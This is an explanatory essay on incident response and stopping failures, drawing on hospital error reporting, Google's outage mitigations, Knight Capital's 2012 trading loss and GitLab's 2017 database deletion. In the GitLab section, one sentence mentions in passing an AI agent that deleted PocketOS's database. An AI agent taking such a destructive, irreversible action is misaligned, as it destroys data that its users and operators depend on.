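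Only one of the 12 episodes, an event that had reached the patient, led to a formal incident report. Another produced some security paperwork, and the other ten never entered the reporting system. When staff caught an error in time, they usually talked it over and perhaps agreed on a new rule for their own team. An anaesthetist who had caught a mix-up between ampoules deliberately left it out of the notes, explaining that doctors by custom record what they did, not what they prevented.

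The staff stayed silent because they feared blame and legal trouble, and because they seldom heard back about the reports they did file. One nurse called the reporting form a "black box". Stopping was easier than reporting, particularly when a protocol required it, because the person who stopped could present it as routine rather than as criticism of a colleague.

Each stop protected one patient, but the hospital learned little from it. After the labelling error, the ward improved its handovers to the laboratory but still had no barcodes, so the same mistake could happen again. Ten of the 12 episodes went unreported, but 12 episodes from one hospital are too few to estimate how often stops go unreported. The study does show that a rule requiring staff to stop will not by itself alert anyone outside the room.

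Larger American figures show the same pattern, although they cover actual harm rather than errors caught in time. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) summarises a federal investigation of Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Investigators asked hospitals about 266 harm events, and 49% did not appear in the hospitals' own reporting or surveillance systems. Hospitals probably miss a larger share of the events that harm no one.

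### When there are too many signals

In *High-Reliability Health Care*, Chassin and Loeb (2013) warn that if everyone in an ordinary hospital suddenly reported every hazard they saw, the reports would overwhelm the hospital's capacity to fix the problems. In a system made up mostly of reports, a backlog of repairs is a likelier danger than the one Virginia Mason's executives had feared, that the hospital would never restart after a stop.

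Medical alarms are an example of signals that have become too common. Heart monitors, ventilators and infusion pumps sound an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit, and one patient's devices can sound several hundred alarms a day. Chassin and Loeb estimate that perhaps 85% to 99% of them do not indicate danger. If a patient's devices sound 300 alarms in a day, a nurse has to pick out the 3 to 45 that matter.

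Staff who hear many false alarms stop responding to them, which is known as alarm fatigue. They turn the volume down, move the limits to unsafe levels or switch the alarms off. Between 2009 and June 2012, the Joint Commission's voluntary reporting programme recorded 98 alarm-related events, 80 of which ended in death.

A safety alert from a nurse is less likely to be false than an alarm from a machine, because the nurse has judged the situation and taken the time to report it. But any signal leaves less attention for the next one, even if it doesn't halt anything. The colour grades limit this loss of attention. A loose strip of tape on a stair can wait up to a week, so no executive has to leave a red alert to look at it.

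## How Google handles outages

People use Google's services at every hour, so Google cannot shut them down while someone looks for a fault. Its reliability engineers therefore mitigate an outage first, and look for the root cause and write the postmortem later.

Google's engineers mitigate an outage before diagnosing it mainly because nobody can predict how long a diagnosis will take. Suppose users start seeing errors at noon, a mitigation takes ten minutes, and finding the cause takes anywhere from twenty minutes to five hours. If the engineers mitigate first, the errors end at about 12:10, whatever the cause. If they diagnose first, the errors may last until the evening. In *Generic mitigations*, an article that the publisher O'Reilly produced with Google, Jennifer Mace argues that diagnosis is also very hard to speed up, because engineers who could easily find a fault would probably not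 have introduced it. She therefore measures a response by how long it takes to mitigate the outage, even if the full repair takes much longer.

Google tells its engineers to mitigate an outage before looking for its cause. *Anatomy of an Incident* (Sachto and Walcer, 2022) compares an outage to a leaking roof, where the householder puts a bucket under the drip before looking for the hole. Google's troubleshooting guide takes a similar lesson from aviation, where novice pilots learn that their first job in an emergency is to fly the airplane. The guide says that new reliability engineers often find this order unsettling, especially if they used to develop products. The order has not changed much since Google first published it. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 outage in which people could not find most places in Japan on Google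 Maps. The engineers again mitigated the problem first and wrote the postmortem afterwards.

### Generic mitigations

Engineers prepare generic mitigations because a repair designed for one fault is useless until someone has found that fault. Mace describes seven kinds of generic mitigation.

| Mitigation | What engineers do | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Return the software to a version known to work | Errors that began with a release |
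| Data rollback | Return only the data to an earlier state | Services that build their content from a stream of data |
| Degrade | Make the service do less work but stay up | Overload |
| Upsize | Run more copies of the service | Heavy traffic, or machines that are overloaded for no known reason |
| Block list | Refuse certain requests or users | One request that crashes servers, or one spammer |
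| Drain | Send traffic to another location | Errors confined to one region |
| Quarantine | Isolate one part of the workload | A single user or database row that is disrupting everyone else |

Engineers still need to know roughly what kind of failure they face, but they can often tell from its timing or location. If errors begin just after a release, engineers can roll it back without knowing which line of code is wrong. According to Google, a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it, such as a new configuration or a different kind of load, so the latest change is a good place to start looking for the cause.

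On February 27, 2026, customers using Google's Gemini models began getting errors after a change to a safety filter's settings. According to Google Cloud (2026), monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes. They identified the change, reversed it and added capacity, and service was back to normal within two hours of the first errors. Five days later, Google said only that its full root-cause analysis had begun.

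The wrong mitigation achieves little. In Mace's example, engineers drain traffic from one location because a new release is failing there, then see the same errors half an hour later when the next location receives the release. In Google's invented outage, an engineer reads thousands of lines of logs, rolls the servers back to the previous release, and sees no improvement. A rollback can also make an outage worse, as one did at Knight Capital.

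Even a mitigation that suits the fault may harm users who were unaffected. In mid-2015, lightning struck the power grid near a Google data centre in Belgium four times within two minutes. Many disks briefly lost power while the servers attached to them kept running, and Google's engineers needed to reboot those servers. But some of the servers also hosted customers' healthy virtual machines (rented computers that exist as software), which a reboot would have shut down. The engineers rebooted the servers that had no customers on them, and moved the healthy virtual machines elsewhere before rebooting the rest. They had no procedure for the move and had to write new tools for it during the incident.

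Mace wants teams to build such tools in advance, and she warns that engineers who invent a way to degrade a service during an outage always regret it. Each tool has to be carefully fitted to its service. Adding capacity, for instance, is rarely as simple as starting more copies of one program. Teams also need to practise using the tools. Many believe they have a safe rollback and discover that they don't when they need it, and regular use reveals side effects that nobody could have predicted.

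The aim is a set of buttons that any engineer on duty feels comfortable pressing on the slightest suspicion that they might help. Toyota's fixed-position stop has a similar advantage, since pulling the cord by mistake causes very little disruption. In both cases, someone has done a lot of work in advance so that people can act immediately on weak evidence.

### When engineers leave a service down

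Google lets engineers freeze a system when a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, because losing that data can harm users more than a longer outage.

Google's engineers faced a similar choice in London on October 20, 2026, this time because of a power cut rather than a bug. According to Google Cloud, an underground cable failed while a data centre's other power feed was out of use for repairs. The backup generators did not start because their controller still detected voltage on the disconnected feed. The batteries ran out at 7:00 a.m., and the servers lost power.

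Power was back in the data halls by 8:20, and some systems began to recover. At 8:50, the storage devices were still recovering from the sudden loss of power, so the responders decided not to restore services that would make this worse. To protect the data, they held traffic back for nearly three hours and began readmitting it at 11:45. Most customers' workloads were running again by 13:08. Google Cloud doesn't estimate how much data would otherwise have been lost, so it is unclear whether the delay was justified.

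Google had gone further in the Netherlands in July, after a power failure disabled the cooling in a data centre. It shut down customers' workloads itself because running the equipment in the heat could have put their data at risk, according to a notice copied by Pingoru (2026), a website that tracks outages. Google Cloud (2026) puts the total interruption at 14 hours and 55 minutes.

### Telling people during the repair

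Google advises reliability engineers to declare an incident early, even if they then find a simple fix and close it, because organising a response is harder hours into a growing problem. Declaring an incident brings in other people, each with a role. Google adapted these roles from the Incident Command System, which firefighters established in 1968 to manage wildfires.

The incident commander coordinates the response and assigns the work. The operations lead applies the mitigations, and only the operations team should change the system during the incident. The communications lead sends regular updates to the responders, managers and customers, and answers their questions. Whoever declares the incident usually becomes commander and keeps every role they have not delegated, so in a small incident one engineer may do everything. A large incident may also have a planning lead, who files bug reports,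 orders dinner and arranges handovers.

This division of work lets the updates and the repair proceed at the same time. In Google's fictional example of an outage, an engineer called Mary is trying to work out why data centres are failing while vice presidents ask her when it will be over. She is too busy to answer them, and nobody else has that job. When Google retells the story with roles assigned, a colleague takes command, keeps the vice presidents informed by email and asks someone to start drafting a message to users.

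*Incident Management Guide*, a short introduction to Google's methods by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, says that clear and consistent updates are just as important as technical mitigations. One reason Google gives is that people assume nobody is working on an incident unless someone acknowledges it.

Engineers who know this advice can still be slow to declare an incident. PagerDuty, which makes software for alerting engineers on duty, contributed an example to Google's chapter on incident response. At 7:53 p.m. on October 6, 2017, one of its engineers learned that the servers that synchronize its computers' clocks were drifting, and worked through the prepared steps. A second team joined at 8:20 and a third at 9:17, but nobody declared a major incident until 9:49. One Google team treats any problem that needs a second team as an incident, and by that test PagerDuty was about an hour and a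 half late. PagerDuty may have set a higher bar for a major incident. Customers hardly noticed the fault, although fixing it took until the next morning.

### The cluster-creation outage

Google Kubernetes Engine runs customers' software on clusters, which are groups of machines that work together. At 6:41 one Thursday morning, Pacific time, a pager alerted a London engineer, whom Google calls Zara, that automated tests could not create new clusters. Existing clusters were unaffected. Zara confirmed that customers were having the same trouble and declared an incident at 7:06. By 7:24, almost five hours before the repair, a support engineer had told customers that cluster creation was failing in western Europe.

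Mitigation took much longer. The first responders pursued separate leads with little coordination. New machines were failing to obtain a security certificate, but the network, the available capacity and the signing process all seemed fine when the engineers checked them one by one. At 8:45, a more experienced engineer named Il-Seong arrived at the Seattle office. He compared the times of that day's release and the alerts, and ruled the release out.

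By 9:10, a dozen people were in the chat channel, but they had found neither a cause nor a mitigation. Zara handed command to Il-Seong, who put her in charge of operations and appointed a communications lead. An email then went out asking experts to join. One of them, a security engineer, noticed that the program that signs certificates was not starting, apparently because the packaged copy it runs from, called an image, was corrupt. A test download of the image failed in Europe but worked in the United States. At 9:56, the team had a plausible cause: a bad image on DockerHub, a public library outside Google's control.

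The team then tried to mitigate the fault it thought it had found. Some engineers worked with Docker on a repair, while others rebuilt the configuration so that clusters would fetch the image from somewhere else. The rebuild took about an hour. It was 90% complete at 10:59 when the team discovered another part of the system that used the same source and had to start again.

Meanwhile, an engineer named Tugay suggested intercepting the requests to DockerHub and answering them from a store of copies inside Google. When he began to set this up, he found that Google was already doing this. At 11:29 he told the others that the clusters were getting the image from Google's store, not DockerHub. The engineer responsible for the store got a page at 11:37 and deleted the corrupt copy at 11:59. By 12:11, the errors in Europe had stopped.

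Google concludes that the responders could have ended the outage by 10:00 if they had rolled back all images to a known good state as soon as they knew roughly where the fault was. That would have saved a little over two hours. A rollback would probably have worked even though the team was blaming DockerHub, because engineers can return to an older image without knowing how the current one became corrupt. The new configuration depended much more on whether the team was right about the source.

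The estimate is slightly optimistic. It allows four minutes for the rollback, but the errors took 12 minutes to disappear after the bad copy was deleted. The team also had no rollback tool ready, so Google lists the lack of early generic mitigations as a gap in its preparations.

Even a perfect rollback at 10:00 would have come more than three hours after the page. Other mitigations might not have helped sooner. Only Europe was failing, so responders would normally consider draining traffic to other regions, but customers who ask for a cluster in Europe may need it there. Google says the failure lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes, but the time from page to recovery was five and a half hours. If both figures are right, cluster creation had been failing for over an hour before the page. Faster detection and better early coordination might have saved as much time as the missing tool.

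### Why the Google Home release should have stayed halted

In the Google Home incident of 2017, mitigation worked three times, but the fault still reached every user. A developer had halted the release at 25% of users. The team resumed it because they blamed a known bug that restarted the speech software whenever an app refreshed a speaker's login details. They already planned to fix that bug after the release, so temporarily raising the quota seemed enough.

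The known bug caused some of the extra traffic, but nobody had found the main fault. Each quota increase raised the limit without reducing traffic, which grew as more speakers got the release. If an updated speaker makes 50 times as many requests as an old one, total requests reach about 13 times the normal level when a quarter of speakers have updated, 25 times when half have, and 50 times when all have. A quota that was high enough on May 31, when half the speakers had updated, could be too low on June 3, when the rest had.

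After the mitigation, the complaints stopped because the quota was high enough for the speakers already updated. The team let the release continue because no new reports were coming in, although this didn't mean the quota would be enough for the remaining speakers. The engineers were still looking for the cause, but miscommunication between those working on the speakers and those working on the servers had sent them in the wrong direction.

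The release then reached everyone on a Saturday, when few developers were available, although Google's practice was to release only on business days. On Sunday, the developer on duty saw high error rates in one cluster of servers and asked for its traffic to be drained to other clusters. The errors moved with the traffic, because the shortage was in the quota rather than in any one cluster. The drain did not mitigate the outage, but it gave the team more evidence that the quota was the problem.

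Google concluded that the release should have waited until the team found the root cause. More quota could protect people who already had the faulty version, but protecting those about to receive it required removing the cause. Nobody urgently needed version 1.88, so the team could have waited.

### How reliability engineers stop their own line

Engineers are reluctant to stop a running service, but they can usually stop changes to it with little disruption. The stream of new releases is therefore their closest equivalent to Toyota's conveyor. In a staged rollout, they give a new version to a small share of users or a single region, check for errors, and widen the release only if the new version seems to be working properly. If something goes wrong, they halt the rollout, and everyone who has not yet received the new version keeps the old one.

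They can also halt releases when a service has failed too often. A team sets a reliability target, and the failures that the target permits are its error budget. A target of 99.9% over 30 days leaves a budget of 0.1%, which allows about 43 minutes of complete outage or 1,000 failures per million requests. While budget remains, developers can release new versions and take some risks. Once it runs out, the usual policy is a release freeze, in which the team ships only urgent repairs and security fixes and works on reliability until the service meets its target again.

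Like a halt triggered by the andon cord, a release freeze follows automatically from a rule people agreed on beforehand, so nobody has to win an argument with a manager who wants the new feature out. But a single pull of the cord can stop Toyota's line, whereas a freeze usually comes after failures have accumulated. A service with many users will always produce some errors by chance, so the freeze rule is closer to the policy in Kim's model that waits for a second defect before stopping the machine. A big enough outage can still trigger a freeze at once, since three hours of complete failure would use up more than four months of a 99.9% budget.

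Freezes delay improvements as well as new faults. Google still uses error budgets, and in *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe a newer use for them, as one input to software that assesses the risk of an AI agent's proposed action.

### The outage of June 12, 2025

A staged rollout can catch only faults that appear during the rollout. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's notice that reproduces Google's full report, describes a fault that a staged rollout missed. Service Control is the program that checks whether requests to Google's cloud services have permission and are within their quotas. On May 29, 2025, Google added a quota check to it and released the code region by region. Nothing went wrong during the rollout, because the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody had made one yet.

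At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the system, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region and crashed again each time it restarted. Google had not put the code behind a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers install new code and then turn it on for a few projects at a time. Google said engineers would have caught the fault before it reached customers if it had.

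Engineers began work on the outage within two minutes and knew the root cause within ten, before they mitigated the outage. Google's rule allows this order when the cause is obvious early. The developers had prepared a mitigation, a "red button" that switched off the new check. It was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout was complete within 40, about half an hour after engineers found the cause.

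Most regions then recovered, but the mitigation created a new problem in some of the larger ones. In Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and the region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. Google stopped the line as soon as service was back, freezing all changes to Service Control and manual policy updates until it could repair the system properly.

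Google posted its first public notice of the outage at 11:46, according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), which preserves the notices with their times. That was about an hour after the crashes began and some 20 minutes after the red button had reached every region. Google says the notice was late because the same outage had taken down its public status page.

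By then many customers had already noticed the outage. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* notes that tens of thousands of reports on outage-tracking sites, and the first news stories, came before Google's notice. GitLab, a Google customer, says in its *Incident Review* that its engineers could not open a support case because Google's console was not working. They used chat and email instead, and waited about 20 minutes for Google to acknowledge the problem.

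Google promised to communicate faster, but its public notices in three outages the following year came even later. These were the Gemini and London outages and one in Oregon on August 20, 2026, when maintenance on fibre-optic cables left too little network capacity. According to Google Cloud (2026), engineers moved traffic off the congested network and brought it back in stages once the capacity returned.

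| Outage | Time from first impact to first public notice | Time from first impact to main recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, June 12, 2025 | 57 minutes | 3 hours |
| Gemini models, February 27, 2026 | 3 hours 35 minutes | 1 hour 58 minutes |
| Oregon, August 20, 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| London, October 20, 2026 | 2 hours 35 minutes | 6 hours 8 minutes |

Google posted the public notice of the Gemini outage more than an hour and a half after the service had recovered. Some customers may have heard sooner, because Google Cloud uses its public page mainly for broad and severe incidents and notifies affected customers of smaller ones through a personalised service. The public times are therefore an upper limit on how long those customers waited for notice.

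We also can't infer much from the delays about how quickly Google's engineers told each other. In London, monitoring alerted them four minutes after the power failed, and they started work immediately. Telling customers is a separate task and can lag even when engineers know within minutes. After the outage, Google said it would develop a way to turn alerts into customer notices automatically when an incident affects a whole location.

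## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading

Knight Capital was a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell shares so that other investors can trade when they want to. In 2012 it handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of August 1, its software sent out millions of unintended orders, and its engineers made the problem worse with a rollback. The episode lasted about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million. Its revenue for the entire previous quarter was $289 million, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012).

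The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), the engineer John Allspaw warns against treating the order as a postmortem. The SEC was checking whether Knight had followed SEC rules, and it did not try to explain why the staff's actions made sense to them at the time.

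### The old code on the eighth server

The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. SMARS once had a feature called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending small orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. J. R. Varma considers this untested change the biggest of Knight's failures (*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, jrvarma.in).

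In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme that would offer small investors slightly better prices from August 1. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old feature's flag, a yes-or-no setting sent with an order. A flagged order would go to the new programme if the server had the new code, but would start Power Peg if the server had the old code.

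Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. The staged release did not expose the mistake, presumably because no flagged orders arrived until the programme began. The faulty code behind Google's 2025 outage also went unused throughout its rollout.

### From the first email to the last order

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., while SMARS was handling pre-market orders. An internal system began sending a group of employees emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

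When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, in 74 other companies.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts at the opening, and the head of the NYSE later told investors that the exchange had contacted the firm "within minutes". A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) puts the first call at about 9:35.

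Finding the source took much longer, and SMARS kept sending orders in the meantime. The account held positions from several systems, and the tool that displayed them fell behind when trading was heavy. Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* cites two unnamed people who said that staff looked through eight sets of software before working out what had happened. The emails could have narrowed the search to SMARS, but nobody used them.

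At some point the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. New flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC's order does not give the time of the rollback, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss it caused. The analysis of trading volume in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, is the best public clue to the pace of events. Total volume on the NYSE was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above in the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the usual level, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. These figures also include other firms' trades, so the climb before 9:58 may have had several causes.

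Accounts also differ on who ended the faulty trading. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) reports that Knight disabled the faulty program by 10:15, but the Journal's sources said the exchange called several times and then decided to shut the firm off.

### Why the earlier version was unsafe

The rollback was reasonable to try. Knight had just released new software, and the trouble began on the first morning of its use. Google's engineers reverse the latest change when they see this pattern. Allspaw asks whether anyone should be surprised that a team in this position would return to the last working version. Knight's engineers were right to suspect the release, because the faulty trading would not have happened without it.

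But the release had changed both the code on the servers and the meaning of the flag, and removing the new code did not restore the flag's old meaning.

| | Code on the seven servers | Flagged orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Old | None arriving | Power Peg stayed dormant |
| At the opening on August 1 | New | Arriving | The servers handled orders correctly |
| After the rollback | Old | Still arriving | Power Peg ran on these servers as well |

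The old version had worked for years because nothing activated Power Peg. Once flagged orders began arriving, the old version caused the faulty trading, and the eighth server was already running it. If SMARS spread its orders evenly, the rollback raised the share of new flagged orders that reached Power Peg from one in eight to all of them.

A rollback therefore has to restore the earlier state of the incoming orders as well as the software. The engineers could have made this rollback safe by first blocking flagged orders, although that would have meant leaving the new programme on its first day. They could also have rolled back one healthy server and watched it before touching the other six. Each option takes only a little longer than a full rollback, but both are easier to think of when one already knows about the flag. Allspaw's warning about hindsight applies here, and the SEC's order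 does not describe what the engineers could see on their screens.

The misunderstanding may have continued after the incident. In a statement the next day, Knight Capital Group (2012) linked the erroneous orders to its installation of trading software and said it had removed that software.

### Disconnecting was also a mitigation

Knight's engineers made things worse by trying a standard mitigation, a rollback, but the case doesn't necessarily count against the mitigate-first rule. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would also have been a mitigation, and it would have stopped the unwanted orders whatever was causing them, whether one server was faulty or all eight. The engineers could then have studied the code and tried the rollback with no orders going out.

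Knight's response was closer to diagnosing first. Its staff searched for the cause while the harm continued, then changed the live system based on a theory that was partly wrong. The case is good evidence against that kind of live repair, but it gives no reason to think the staff should have understood the fault before trying to limit the damage.

Disconnecting would have had drawbacks for Knight, which was a market maker. Cendrowski (2012) explains in *Why Knight won't be the only one* that many high-speed traders can switch off as soon as they sense trouble, but market makers have to stay open unless there is a major error. Knight's customers also relied on it to fill their orders. Still, millions of unwanted orders would surely have qualified as a major error, and customers could send their orders elsewhere. TD Ameritrade, one of the brokers that used Knight, described it as one of many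 destinations.

SMARS accounted for roughly 1% of US share trading, against about 10% for Knight as a whole, so disconnecting SMARS alone might have left most of the firm's trading unaffected. Staff who had not yet identified SMARS would have had to disconnect much more, which probably made the decision harder. The unread emails would have helped most with that decision.

Delay was far more expensive, with losses averaging about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. Knight could undo very little of the trading. The NYSE reviewed 140 stocks and cancelled trades only in the six whose prices had moved by 30% or more. Knight sold the unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount and survived through a $400 million rescue that gave most of the company to outside investors.

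Power Peg was a persistent failure that required an immediate stop, like the broken thread in Toyoda's loom, but Knight had no rule requiring its engineers to stop the system. The SEC found that the engineers needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market", and that the firm had no supervisory procedures for responding to incidents.

Allspaw doubts that anyone can prescribe a diagnosis in a document, and he thinks people learn to respond well through practice. He is probably right about diagnosis, but a rule for disconnecting can be much simpler because it needs only a measurement and a limit. For example, the rule could be to cut off any system that sends many times more orders than its customers have placed.

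### What the market access rule required

Knight should have had such limits already, and software should have enforced them. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and it was fully in force by the end of November 2011. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would take the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

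The SEC derived the duty to disconnect a faulty system from a general requirement to manage the risks of market access, since the rule does not mention disconnection. In Knight's case, though, the specific requirements might have been enough, because a program that rejects every order beyond a limit has much the same effect as a halt.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up, but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. Its monitoring tool did not display the limit or send an alert when the account passed it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both purchases and sales. If they had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Even at a fiftieth of that pace, they would have passed it in less than a minute.

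The firm did have automatic halts elsewhere. One trading group had strategies that shut down after losing a set amount. In October 2011, another part of Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data left over from a weekend exercise. Afterwards, Knight changed that system to stop quoting prices as soon as one of its quotes led to a trade. The SEC criticised the firm for fixing only that problem without asking whether other systems needed similar limits.

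Varma finds some of the SEC's criticism unreasonable. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, and he compares a second set of checks inside SMARS to making every part of a program verify the user's password again. The comparison doesn't hold because SMARS created new orders as well as passing them along, and the earlier checks could not catch a fault that arose after them. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, as the SEC suggested, would have caught the problem quickly.

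Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Automatic halts in trading now

On August 1, circuit breakers automatically paused trading in individual stocks whose prices had moved sharply, according to a statement by Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012). These breakers respond to a stock's price, regardless of who is trading it, so they could not stop Knight from sending orders in all the other stocks.

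Exchanges now also offer halts aimed at a single firm. In a 2020 filing with the SEC, the NYSE proposed optional limits that let the exchange act automatically when a firm breaches them. One caps the total value of a firm's purchases and sales in a day. The SEC explains that this cap counts both as positive amounts. If it instead subtracted sales from purchases, Knight's $6.65 billion position would have counted as only about $350 million.

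The exchange can respond to a breach by notifying the firm, blocking new orders, or blocking new orders and cancelling those still open. According to the rule text published by the SEC, a blocked firm cannot resume until it consents, so trading does not restart automatically while staff are still looking for the fault. More controls followed in 2023, after which traders asked for a limit on the overall rate of orders (SEC, 2024). The NYSE now lists such a limit, along with a cap on duplicate orders and a kill switch that cancels a firm's orders and blocks new ones.

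Firms remain responsible for their own controls. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, describes two kinds of block. A hard block rejects an order, while a soft block holds it until an employee has reviewed it and recorded a reason for releasing it. A soft block suits an unusual order that may be genuine, but it would be a poor defence against a program sending thousands of orders a second if staff could release them in bulk.

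The limits are hard to choose. Firms dislike being cut off from the market, and Markets Media's *Stronger trading safeguards needed* reports a concern that they would set kill-switch thresholds to avoid it. FINRA's examiners still find firms that set unreasonable limits for their business or lack adequate procedures for changing limits during the day. At Knight's average pace, a $1 billion limit would have taken nearly seven minutes to stop the trading.

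## GitLab's accidental deletion of its own database

GitLab.com is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. In January 2017, its accounts, comments and project records were in one live database, separate from the code. A second server, the standby, kept a continuously updated copy of this database, ready to take over if the live server failed. On the night of January 31, an engineer accidentally deleted the live database while trying to repair the standby.

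GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives the company's account. *Database Incident* (zph, 2017) is a copy of the engineers' working notes that a reader saved a few hours after the deletion. Some times in the two documents differ by about an hour. Both use UTC, which was an hour behind the engineer's local time in the Netherlands.

### A repair that used up the spare copy

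At about 17:20 the engineer copied the live database to GitLab's staging environment, a separate set of servers for testing. A program did this every night, but he wanted fresher data to test a way of spreading the load across several database servers.

That evening, spam overloaded the live database. GitLab's software added to the load by trying to delete an employee's account, which a troll had reported for abuse. The standby fell behind, and the live server discarded its log of some recent changes before the standby had copied them. The standby could no longer catch up, so the engineers had to rebuild it from scratch.

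They first wiped the standby's data, because the copying tool needs an empty directory. The tool then failed to start, apparently because the live server allowed too few connections. The engineer raised the limit, but the live server failed to restart until he also lowered another setting, which had caused no trouble for almost a year. After that the tool ran but printed nothing.

The silence was normal, because the tool waits for the live server to get ready. Simon Riggs, a developer of the database software PostgreSQL, put the usual wait at about four minutes in EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017). Another GitLab engineer knew about the wait but was not around that night, and GitLab's written instructions did not explain it clearly.

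The engineer had planned to sign off at about 11 p.m. his time, but he stayed to work on the standby. According to the notes, "frustration begins to kick in". Nearly an hour and a half later, he guessed that the failed attempts had left files in the standby's directory and decided to delete the directory again. He ran the command on the live server by mistake. He noticed after a second or two and stopped it at 23:27 UTC, but only 4.5 GB of about 310 GB of data remained.

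The missing log entries suggest that the standby did need rebuilding. Riggs thought that rebuilding it had probably been unnecessary, since a lag of 4 GB is sometimes normal, but he was writing the next day, before GitLab had published its postmortem. The old copy on the standby probably held everything up to an hour or two before the deletion. If the engineers had moved it aside rather than wiping it, assuming the disk had room, GitLab might have lost an hour or two of data instead of six. But the live database was still intact when they wiped the standby, so they had little reason to think they would need the old copy.

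The repair could also have waited. GitLab's chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij, told the magazine Increment that the engineers were not dealing with an outage at that point. Stopping for the night would have been a real risk, because the site would have had no standby after a week of heavy load. But in the morning a rested engineer could have asked a colleague why the tool was printing no output.

### The missing backups

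After the deletion, the engineers looked for a backup. GitLab had several ways of copying its data, but almost none of them could help.

| Possible source of the data | State after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Standby server | Wiped earlier that evening |
| Daily backup sent to Amazon's storage service | No files there |
| Snapshots of the servers' disks by Microsoft's Azure, which hosted them | Not switched on for the database servers |
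| Automatic nightly snapshot for staging | Almost 24 hours old |
| The engineer's own snapshot for staging | About six hours old |

The daily backup had been failing because it used PostgreSQL 9.2 tools on a version 9.6 database. Each failure triggered a warning email, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab's staff therefore never received the warnings, unlike the staff at Knight Capital, who had received warning emails but not read them. Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups.

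GitLab had left the Azure snapshots off because it assumed its other methods were sufficient. The staging snapshots worked, but GitLab had designed them for testing, not disaster recovery. The best remaining copy existed only because the engineer had wanted recent data for an unrelated experiment.

### From the mistake to the restoration

Like the AI agent that deleted PocketOS's database, the engineer had caused the damage himself. After stopping the command, he told his colleagues in the company's chat rooms, as Sijbrandij recalled it, "I've made a big mistake, and we have an incident". Several minutes later, the monitoring system raised an alarm and paged a different engineer, who was on duty.

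According to the notes, one colleague asked about undeleting the files, and another replied that this was impossible. A third suggested that some files might survive if a running program still had them open, but the engineer explained that PostgreSQL does not keep all its files open. He had not been able to find the regular backups. A colleague reported that they seemed to be only a few bytes in size, and another worked out that the software versions did not match.

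GitLab took the site offline. With its database almost empty, the site could provide little service, so shutting it down disrupted users much less than shutting down a working site would have.

Before restoring anything, the team copied the data it still had. It backed up the staging data at 00:36 and had archived the remains of the live database by 01:18. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Corruption* page similarly recommends stopping the server and copying every file before trying to repair a damaged database, because people often destroy recoverable data in the attempt. GitLab's database was deleted rather than corrupted, but in both cases a copy lets engineers try again if the first repair goes wrong.

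The team then copied the staging database back to the live server. The copying took most of the outage because GitLab used slow disks for staging to save money. The restored copy also lacked webhooks, the settings GitLab uses to notify other programs of changes. GitLab removes them from staging so that tests do not send real notifications, so the engineers had to recover them from a separate copy. They also raised the database's ID counters by 100,000 so that new records could not reuse the IDs of lost ones.

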